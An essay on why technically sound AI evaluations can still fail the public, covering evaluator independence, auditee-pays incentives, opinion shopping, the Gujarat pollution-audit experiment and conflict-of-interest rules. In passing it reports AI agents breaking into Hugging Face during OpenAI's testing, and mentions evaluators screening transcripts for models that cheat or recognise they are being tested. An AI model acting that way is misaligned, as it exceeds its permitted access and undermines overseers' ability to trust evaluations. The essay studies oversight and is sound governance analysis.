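# Why technically sound AI evaluations can fail the public interest, and how audit design can help

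## What an AI evaluation is for, and how a sound one can fail the public

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, or of its developer's practices, meant to inform a judgement about capability or risk. Evaluators usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, such as breaking into a computer network. Some look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for, and others examine a company's safety procedures. As NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explained in September 2026, a developer that finds its model very capable at hacking may make it refuse certain requests from the general public, and a developer that finds bad behaviour may disclose it or postpone the release.

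An audit is a formal evaluation against stated criteria, whose conclusion outsiders should be able to rely on. The usual comparison is financial auditing, in which an independent accountant examines a company's private books and publishes an opinion that investors trust without ever seeing the books themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for the companies with the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. Outside experts would get deep access to confidential information, check the companies' safety claims and measure their practices against standards.

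Some writers use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably, but *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reserves "audit" for the whole formal process and "evaluation" for the procedure underneath it, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of scored questions) or a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to provoke failures). In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) thinks the confusion over terms does real damage, because people who agree on a word may want different things from it. She lists four aims: informing people about a system's characteristics and risks, judging whether safeguards are adequate, communicating impacts to those concerned, and changing what companies do. She suggests that commercial developers probably see most of this as voluntary management of business risk, while public interest advocates want to understand the effects on society and to help regulators enforce the law.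 An evaluation can therefore fully serve a developer's purpose while doing little for an advocate's.

### Who evaluates, and who relies on the result

Developers who test their own systems are first-party evaluators. They know the system best and have access to all the relevant material. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, reported in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that in-house evaluation was then more mature and robust than independent evaluation, but that companies may also judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

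A third-party evaluator is an outside body with no stake in the result. Several kinds of organisation do this work:

- Non-profits include Transluce, a research laboratory, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models.
- Apollo Research used to belong in the same group, but in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission.
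- Commercial firms include Scale AI, whose main business is training data. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute picked it as the first outside firm to test models on the institute's behalf, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported; developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute.
- Governments have set up institutes of their own, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network for the science of evaluation.

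People disagree about whether a hired evaluator is a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for organisations that have no contract with the developer, and classes contractors as second parties. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) allows for independent bodies engaged specifically to carry out an audit, but notes that a hired consultant's pay may disqualify the work as external oversight. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Under the stricter 2024 definition, none of the resulting work would be third-party. The looser usage seems more practical, since an evaluator can hardly see confidential material without signing something, but it requires the evaluator to have "no stake in the result", which is a matter of degree.

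Many more people use evaluation results than read the reports closely. Developers use them to help decide what to release. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wants outside assessments to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developers' expertise. UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) points out that governments and businesses need good measurements to assess AI for their own purposes. Insurers and investors have similar needs. Policymakers are supposedly a main audience too, but the ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed thought that reports were more useful to other evaluators. Policymakers have little time or technical background and read the reports at a high level, so they will tend to remember a conclusion without the conditions it depends on.

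### The steps of an evaluation

An AI evaluation requires six steps, though their order varies in practice and some overlap.

1. Commissioning. Somebody decides that an evaluation will take place, picks the evaluator and agrees the terms, including time and money.
2. Choice of questions. The parties settle which risks to examine, and which to leave out.
3. Access. The developer supplies a version of the system, and perhaps internal documents, records and conversations with staff.
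4. Testing. The evaluator runs the tasks, scores the answers and works out how certain the scores are.
5. Reporting. Somebody writes up the findings, and somebody decides how much of the text to publish.
6. Decision. The developer, a customer or a government acts on the findings, or doesn't.

An evaluation is technically sound if it measures what it claims to measure, with adequate method and honest statistics, within its stated scope. Most of these requirements concern the fourth step. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a fair idea of what soundness requires in its guidance for outside evaluators. It recommends that they define exactly what they are measuring, justify their choice of tasks, and try to bring out abilities the model has but doesn't display by default, which the field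 calls elicitation. It also recommends that they start with small trial runs, keep logs, report statistical uncertainty, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised that it was being tested.

Some of this advice also improves the neighbouring steps. Stating in advance what the test excludes improves the choice of questions, and printing error bars improves the report. But the network states that the guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, and an evaluator could follow all of the advice above without having any say over the topic, the version of the model or what happens afterwards.

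Because an evaluation only has to be sound "within its stated scope," institutional pressure, such as a short deadline, can narrow that scope without making the evaluation unsound. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release, but that it received only four. According to AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. NPR reported that SecureBio narrowed its assessment. A conscientious evaluator ought to do that, since claiming less keeps the test sound, but it also means a reader can't detect this kind of pressure by checking the statistics.

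Published reports reflect the same imbalance. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, rating each from 0 to 2 for how fully it disclosed different kinds of information. Scope averaged 1.25 and procedure 1.15, while access and resources averaged 0.35. The integrity of the process, which covers how evaluators were chosen and paid, averaged 0.15. Only three of the 20 reports gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the evaluators. These are coarse scores for disclosure, and a report with a low score may describe an excellent evaluation, but its readers have no way to find out.

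### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield is about to release a new model and hires a respected outside laboratory to test whether the model can break into a corporate network without human help. The laboratory prepares 60 realistic exercises, gives the model good tools, checks the transcripts for cheating and technical faults, and finds that the model completes none of the exercises. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^60, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.05. The laboratory therefore reports with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at such tasks less than about one time in twenty, and there is no mistake in its testing or its report.

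Larkfield chose network intrusion as the topic, although its own staff were more worried about fraud. The copy of the model it supplied was two months older than the one it meant to sell, and in those two months it had trained the model further on programming. Larkfield also had the right to approve the published text, and it had fixed the release date before the testing began.

The report is still useful, because a reader can conclude from it that the older version, with those tools and on tasks of that kind, very probably fails at least 95% of the time. The reader can't conclude that the version on sale fails as often, since the extra training could have changed the very ability being tested. The report also contains no evidence about fraud, and its lack of caveats means little because the company could have removed them. The reader also can't infer that Larkfield released the model because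 the test went well, since it would apparently have released it on the same day whatever the result.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that the model is dangerous or the laboratory dishonest. Nothing in the story supports either.

Disclosure would solve part of the problem. Bogen recommends that evaluators state which version they examined and decide before the test what result would be cause for concern. If evaluators also disclosed who chose the topic and who approved the text, a careful reader could discount the finding by roughly the right amount. But disclosure would not change the release date, so even a complete and candid report could come out too late to inform any decision.

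Larkfield is an invented combination of familiar elements. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to the November agreements partly because OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they spoke to.

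Still, a developer's involvement can improve an evaluation. After METR (then called ARC Evals) tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach, since getting a model to perform near its limits is hard and most of the expertise is in the companies. Larkfield's engineers might have improved the laboratory's test in the same way. The problem in the example is the company's control over what the laboratory examined and what it could say.

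### Whose interest counts

For AI evaluations, the public interest is the interest of everyone affected by a system, including people who don't build, buy or use it, in having accurate and usable knowledge of its risks. People disagree about which harms count and how much. Someone who fears that AI will help terrorists build a biological weapon will think a month of biology testing well spent, while a job applicant just rejected by an automated system may wonder why nobody spent that month testing for discrimination. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the standards for judging AI systems rest on human values, and better measurement will not change that.

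The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. It gives the example of a New York City law on hiring tools whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. A developer might answer that evaluators have limited time and should spend it on the worst outcomes. Both positions are reasonable, and evidence about how evaluations work cannot decide between them.

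People who disagree about what the public interest is can still agree that an evaluation fails the public when it misleads readers about what the evaluator tested or found. Testing an old model in place of a new one without disclosing it, for example, is a failure whichever harms people care about most. Whether it is a failure to study one harm rather than another depends on one's view of what matters, and critics who allege such a failure should say which view they are relying on.

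### An early list of failures

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave an early list of ways audits go wrong for reasons other than bad method. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, they mainly argue that auditors who can only send queries to a model and read the answers will miss problems they could find with access to its internal workings and development records. In an appendix, they concede that even this access would not be enough, and list seven further difficulties. One is the technical problem that tools for examining advanced models are still inadequate, and the other six concern institutions.

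The first problem is a lack of resources. Testing advanced systems takes computing power and expertise, and looking for their faults may not be profitable. The second is narrow scope. Early outside audits of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, covered dangerous capabilities but apparently not misinformation, discrimination or resistance to deliberate attack. The third is conflicts of interest, which are ties that could bias an evaluator's judgement or would lead a reasonable outsider to trust the result less. Casper and colleagues trace them partly to companies' freedom to choose lenient auditors. Finally, audits can exclude viewpoints if the people who design them consult only some of the people a system may harm.

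The remaining two involve the rules themselves. Cosmetic compliance means meeting a requirement in form but not in substance, as when a company makes a show of cooperating with auditors. Regulatory capture means steering rules, standards or regulators towards the interests of the firms they should constrain. A well-resourced company might help write the criteria for its own audits, or decide which auditors receive privileged information.

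This catalogue lists mechanisms but does not measure how often they operate. Much of its support comes from older fields, such as research on credit rating agencies and on how companies respond to regulation. The most alarming possibility is a race to the bottom in which audits grow steadily laxer. Casper and colleagues claim only that this could emerge in AI without adequate regulation.

There is reason to expect trouble with AI audits, because the standards are unclear and auditors apply custom-made tools inconsistently from one developer to the next. Without a settled rule to check against, outsiders have difficulty telling a lenient choice from a defensible one. Staufer and colleagues looked at 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies and found that only eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two called for disclosure of the evaluators' access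 and resources.

AI also has few qualified evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, said that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. A rule that barred everyone with a connection to an AI company might leave too few people to do the work.

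Anyone can buy a car and crash it, but outsiders generally can't inspect the inside of a commercial AI model or its training records. Some of that secrecy is legitimate, because the details might help criminals or competitors. The systems also change so quickly that, Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A sceptic who wants to repeat a test may find that the tested version is no longer available, or that the company never sold it. The sceptic then has to rely on knowing who arranged the evaluation and on what terms, which is the information most often missing from the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined.

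## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

When an AI company wants an outside evaluation, it usually picks the evaluator and often pays for the work. This is called the auditee-pays model, where the auditee is the company being evaluated. Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and many inspectors of goods and factories get their income this way. AI evaluators depend on the model less, because Brundage and colleagues report that their funding combines philanthropy with payments from the companies.

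There are sensible reasons to let an AI company choose and pay its own evaluator. The company that creates a risk pays to check it, no legislature has to fund the work, and the company can choose people it trusts with its secrets. But an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client, and a lot depends on how strong that reason is compared with the reasons to tell the truth.

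### A simple model of candour

Suppose an evaluator has found that a system fails its test, and must decide whether to report the failure or issue a false pass. Call the value of keeping the client V, meaning all the profit the evaluator expects from that client in future, and not just the current fee. An adverse report raises the chance of losing the client by a, so candour costs the evaluator aV on average. A false pass costs nothing unless somebody exposes it. If the chance of exposure is q and the loss on exposure is L (lost clients, lawsuits, a ruined name), the false pass costs qL on average. An evaluator who cares only about money will therefore be candid only if

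qL > aV.

Take an invented case in which V is $5 million, a is 0.5 and q is 0.05. Candour costs $2.5 million on average, so L has to exceed $2.5 million ÷ 0.05, or $50 million, before honesty pays. The threshold is sensitive to the terms of the engagement, as these equally invented variations show:

| Arrangement (V = $5 million throughout) | a | q | Honesty pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company picks the evaluator, little checking | 0.5 | 0.05 | $50 million |
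| Company picks the evaluator, more checking | 0.5 | 0.2 | $12.5 million |
| Outside body picks the evaluator, little checking | 0.1 | 0.05 | $10 million |
| Outside body picks the evaluator, more checking | 0.1 | 0.2 | $2.5 million |

The model assumes a single decision by an evaluator who knows that the system fails, knows the odds and has no conscience. Most real evaluators have a conscience, and many presumably joined the field because they worry about AI. So the inequality describes a pressure on evaluators and doesn't predict what any of them will do.

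A small evaluator can't lose more than it has. If everything it owns and expects to earn is worth $20 million, then L can't exceed $20 million, and in the first row of the table no punishment is large enough to make honesty more profitable. Big firms have more to lose, which ought to help, but the people who would lose the client are often not the people who would bear the loss from a scandal. Arthur Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world, so its L was enormous. Yet, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, it ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which it audited while also earning millions from it in consulting fees.

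The model also assumes that bias is calculated, but it may be unconscious. Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial however hard they try. If that is right, heavier penalties will reduce bias less than the table suggests, because people don't weigh the penalty for a bias they don't know they have.

### Opinion shopping

A company can get a misleading pass even when every evaluator is honest. If five evaluators each independently have a 10% chance of mistakenly passing a system that should fail, the chance that all five fail it is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A company that hires all five therefore has about a 41% chance of getting at least one pass it can publicise. Choosing among evaluators, or among their results, to obtain a favourable conclusion is called opinion shopping.

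The 41% figure is illustrative and assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent and that the company can withhold the other four reports. Evaluators who share tasks and tools will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance towards 10%.

Shopping for an evaluator can seriously mislead readers of the one report that is published. Suppose half of all systems are sound, and an evaluator passes a sound system 90% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. If each company commits to one evaluator in advance, 10% of the systems that pass are unsound. If each company can shop among five, 29% are. The published report might look identical in both cases, with the same careful method and error bars.

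This crude form of shopping is probably rare, because five full evaluations would cost a lot and AI has few evaluators. A company can spend much less by asking around about which evaluators are strict and hiring someone else. No adverse report is then written, so requiring companies to publish every report would not reveal the practice.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they hired and paid themselves. The auditors visited three times a year and were supposed to measure pollutants in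 each plant's waste water and chimney gases.

The old system had strict rules. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificate from the regulator every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But auditors and plants both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so some auditors presumably never took them.

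The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which was enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
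- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, and found that 29% of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a suspiciously low reading would attract more attention. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Readings under the old system averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new system closed between 50% and 70%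 of that gap.

The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The largest reductions were at the plants with the highest readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year (9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second). Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms still reported more truthfully about plants that neither chose nor paid them. So the reform didn't work by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

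The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors paid a higher fee could still take bribes. Without random assignment, back-checks would do little, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. The researchers also have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the results, since they estimate that doing the work properly raised an auditor's costs by about 26,000 rupees per audit, while the fee rose by only 21,000.

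The old rules in Gujarat suggest that certifying AI evaluators and rotating them between companies, as people often propose, may not be enough to make them report honestly. Gujarat did both with its auditors, and they still filed false reports.

### Credit ratings and car emissions

A pollution reading measures a physical quantity, whereas an AI evaluation usually involves a good deal of expert judgement. Credit ratings are more like AI evaluations in that respect. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating.

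Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuer and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in house style alone would produce a steady gap, however much business was at stake. But the companies were not randomly assigned, and large customers may differ from small ones in ways that the two agencies would have judged differently anyway.

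Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so it's hard to blame the weaker judgements on a lack of expertise in the firm.

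*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million car emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, where drivers chose their own testing garage. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of the cars they tested, and they were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Competition normally gives customers more of what they want, and these customers wanted their cars to pass. The study is observational, so local differences between drivers or cars could explain part of the pattern.

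In the model of candour, adding competitors increases a, because the client can replace a strict evaluator more easily. This is a problem for anyone who, like Brundage and colleagues, wants the supply of AI evaluators to grow quickly. More evaluators would bring more testing and expertise, but if developers can still choose freely among them, they would also have more places to take a system after one evaluator has failed it. The present shortage makes a strict evaluator hard to replace.

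It is debatable how much of this applies to AI, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. I expect the basic mechanism to transfer, since it requires only that evaluators want repeat business and that outsiders have trouble spotting leniency.

 The remedies are harder to transfer, for a few reasons.

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two competent people who sample the same pipe should get roughly the same number. AI evaluations are harder to check this way because competent teams can get quite different results from the same model, depending on the tools they give it and how hard they try to bring out its abilities. A gap between two teams' results is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, and a bonus for matching the second team might reward conformity. Having the second team rerun the first team's exact tasks on the same version of the model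 would catch invented or careless results, but not a lenient choice of tasks.

The regulator in Gujarat could have a plant's electricity cut off. Duflo and colleagues suppose that the plants reduced their pollution because they expected more reliable reports to reach a regulator with that power. AI developers mostly submit to evaluations voluntarily, so more honest reports might change their behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

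Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, so most auditors could survive the loss of one client. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and losing any one of them would hurt an evaluator that depends on their fees. The pressure to please clients is therefore stronger than it was in Gujarat. But many experts read a prominent AI evaluation, and some would be eager to find a mistake in it, whereas outsiders rarely read a plant's emissions certificate.

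### Money in AI evaluation

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the non-profit research institute Epoch AI built to measure progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as its partner in developing the benchmark in 2024 and 2025. Epoch published FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's funding until December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on it. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch later said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who contributed problems.

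The late disclosure of OpenAI's funding did harm, whether or not the money biased anything. A reader who saw the benchmark in November had no reason to ask what OpenAI had received in return, and some of the mathematicians had worked on it without knowing they were helping OpenAI. None of this shows that the money made the problems easier or the score false.

Epoch AI now publishes the names of its larger funders and says it will disclose any industry sponsorship or data access agreement. Before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that its donors don't subsidise the client. Its relationship with OpenAI continued in 2026 with an audit of FrontierMath's data and work on a verifier for a related set of unsolved problems, so V in the model is still above zero.

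METR goes further and refuses payment. In July 2026, during testing by OpenAI, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises studying what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that METR took no money from OpenAI for the work.

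METR also turns down donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. But it uses the companies' models for free, which benefits a small organisation. This matters more because, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found, soaring computing costs are squeezing evaluators. An evaluator that takes no fees can still fear losing free use of current models or access to the next one.

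An evaluator can refuse payment only if somebody else funds its work, and donors have recently been generous. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but the growth is plainly large. As recently as November 2025, METR was asking for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work for the following year.

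Evaluators remain small beside the companies they study. CNBC put METR's full-time staff at fewer than 50, and Brundage and colleagues estimated Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Commercial investors have started to take an interest in evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

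Anthropic's outside evaluators may be funded in two different ways. In September the company announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would work inside it as embedded evaluators, testing its safeguards and its models' behaviour. CNBC reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that it is also discussing a partial version of this arrangement with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own money. Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

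If both arrangements go ahead, outsiders may be able to compare what the paid and unpaid evaluators report about the same company. The two groups will differ in skills, tasks and access, so the comparison won't be a clean experiment, but it would be more direct evidence about AI than the evidence from Gujarat.

### Alternatives to auditee-pays

"Auditee pays" covers both who picks the evaluator and who pays. In the model, the danger comes from the client's ability to switch evaluators (a). A company can't switch if somebody else assigns the evaluator, even if the company pays a compulsory fee. If it picks its own evaluator, it can still drop a strict one when the government pays. This suggests that control over selection matters more than the source of the money, but the Gujarat experiment changed both, so it can't confirm this.

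**Assignment by lottery or regulator.** This option addresses selection directly and has the best evidence behind it. Its main drawback is that it requires the legal power to impose an evaluator on an unwilling company, and the staff to run the system. It also works best when evaluators are interchangeable, and AI evaluators aren't. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biology and Transluce on methods that look inside the model. A lottery would have to run separately for each speciality, and it would make little difference where only one or two candidates were qualified. Companies also have a legitimate interest in who sees their secrets. A limited right to reject candidates on stated security grounds might satisfy them, but each rejection would give the company back some of the choice the lottery was meant to remove.

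Licensing evaluators is a weaker safeguard than assigning them. Fathom has proposed that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and California's governor signed two bills on such bodies in September 2026. Fathom's Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big companies for revenue and start rubber-stamping. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but if developers choose freely from the licensed list, they can still shop for a lenient one, as plants did among Gujarat's certified auditors.

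Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. When they wrote in 2025, these companies were each spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to the average audit fees of large American listed companies. Because the contribution is a percentage, the fund would grow with the industry.

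With the fund, evaluators would no longer depend on any one company for money, but they would depend on the industry as a whole. Companies may all prefer lenient evaluators, and because contributions are voluntary, any company could threaten to stop paying. Cooperation between competitors also raises antitrust concerns. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and that evaluators have a protected channel for reporting interference. They suggest that the industry's Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, which would make the early choice of administrator and rules especially important.

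If the industry has to pay a compulsory levy, companies can't threaten to withdraw their funding. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. However, a levy requires legislation, and a national law may not reach every foreign developer. Companies would also have a strong interest in who administers the money, so a levy run by an industry body could have much the same weakness as a voluntary fund.

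**Public money.** Governments can pay evaluators from general taxation or employ them directly. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. Public funding means an evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for money, and it spreads the cost over the people the evaluator is meant to protect. But taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to check the products of some of the world's richest companies, and a budget that depends on ministers exposes evaluators to political pressure. Governments can also give private evaluators smaller sums without making them wholly dependent on the state. METR, for instance, is supported by UK AISI and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

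An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know how large they are likely to be, so it has a financial reason to hire an evaluator who tells the truth. Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers or regulators particularly worth attention. But an insurer has little reason to pay for tests of harms that its policy excludes or that victims can't sue over. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be global and systemic, unlike the localised risks of car accidents, and that insurance will give the right incentives only if strong liability laws make developers answer for the harm they cause. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to catastrophes.

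Hospitals, banks and other large customers of AI companies could pay for evaluations, as investors pay some rating agencies. They would want accurate answers about the products they buy. But each would rather read an evaluation that another customer paid for, and none has much reason to fund research into harms to people outside its business.

Donations already support METR, allowing it to refuse fees, and they require no new law. But donors can change their minds, and most of the money can come from one source. Of the donations that Epoch AI lists with an amount, more than 95% by value came from a single funder, Coefficient Giving. That total leaves out small gifts and Epoch's income from contracts, but losing this donor would hurt more than losing most clients. Donors can also have financial stakes in AI companies, and they may fund research on the risks that interest them most, leaving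 research on other harms without funding.

Brundage and colleagues list most of these options but recommend none, because evidence on how well they work is so limited. That seems fair, since the Gujarat trial tested one package in one industry, and even then the researchers had to raise the money for the auditors themselves.

In the meantime, better contracts could reduce the pressure without a new institution. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required upfront payment for ratings. An AI company could likewise pay its evaluator in full before any results come in. A fixed term of several years, with no right to cancel after an adverse finding, would reduce the pressure while the contract lasts, though an evaluator near the end of its term would still be thinking about renewal. Companies could also announce each engagement when it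 begins, so that readers would notice if a report never appeared, but an announcement would not reveal which strict evaluators the company had avoided.

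## Shared staff, shareholdings and donors

An evaluator that takes no fees can still have a conflict of interest. Its staff may have worked for the company they are evaluating, hope to work there, or own shares in it. Its donors may have invested in the company or in a competitor. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would make evaluators less dependent on fees, but they also worry about evaluators who hold equity they can't yet sell and evaluators who later take jobs at the companies they assessed.

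### How a tie can bend a sound test

In the invented Larkfield example, a laboratory tested the company's model on 60 hacking exercises and the model completed none. Suppose that in one exercise the model did get into the network, but through an unintended configuration mistake. The lead evaluator could discard the run as a technical fault, or count it as a success, reasoning that real networks contain mistakes too. If she discards it, the laboratory can still be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 5%. If she counts it, that limit rises to about 8%, and the headline changes from "the model never broke in" to "the model broke in once".

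Both choices are defensible, so a reviewer will find no error in her work either way. Evaluators make many choices like this, including how long to keep trying to draw out an ability, whether to accept an engineer's explanation of an odd result, and whether to write that they found no evidence of a danger or that they couldn't rule it out. If a tie influences several of these choices in the same direction, the report can mislead even though each choice was reasonable.

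If the lead evaluator used to work at Larkfield, she may share its view of which risks are serious, and a harsh report would embarrass her friends there. She may also have signed an agreement not to criticise the company, as some people who left OpenAI did. If she left on bad terms, she may instead be too harsh.

A job that an evaluator hopes to get at an AI company probably influences her more than one she has left, because her report could affect whether she gets it. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, which should make such a job less attractive. But METR is a non-profit and can't offer shares, and shares in a company about to list on the stock market could be worth far more than the salary.

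Her interest is easier to calculate when she already owns shares. If she has $400,000 of Larkfield's shares and expects a bad report to cut their price by 5%, she stands to lose $20,000 by reporting candidly. Her household loses the same amount if her husband owns the shares. If her brother owns them, she loses nothing herself but may still care about his loss.

An investment by a developer's competitor can instead bias the evaluator against that developer. An evaluator partly owned by Larkfield's rival might find fault too readily, and Larkfield could dismiss even fair criticism as the rival's work.

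Donors can influence a non-profit's evaluations without asking for anything, because staff know who the main donors are and can guess what they would dislike. This probably has little effect on any one scoring decision, but donors can affect which projects exist. The direction of the influence is hard to predict, because a donor with AI shares may prefer reassuring results, while one who gives out of fear of AI may prefer alarming ones.

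### The evaluators' own rules

In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. No uniform rules define who counts as independent. The closest is AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND among the other founding members, and adds that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. So the rules by which outsiders are supposed to judge evaluators' independence were written by the evaluators themselves, who know the work better than anyone but must also follow them.

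Much of AEF-1 concerns working conditions. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise these as enough access, computing power and time, together with freedom over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has published two critical essays on the Forum, sets out its rules on conflicts of interest in the second of them, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026):

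- Control (section 2.2). The company under evaluation must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Disclosure (section 2.4). The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
- Equity (section 2.4(3)). The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the company holds in it.
- Employment (section 2.4(5)). The evaluator must answer whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the company or a direct competitor.

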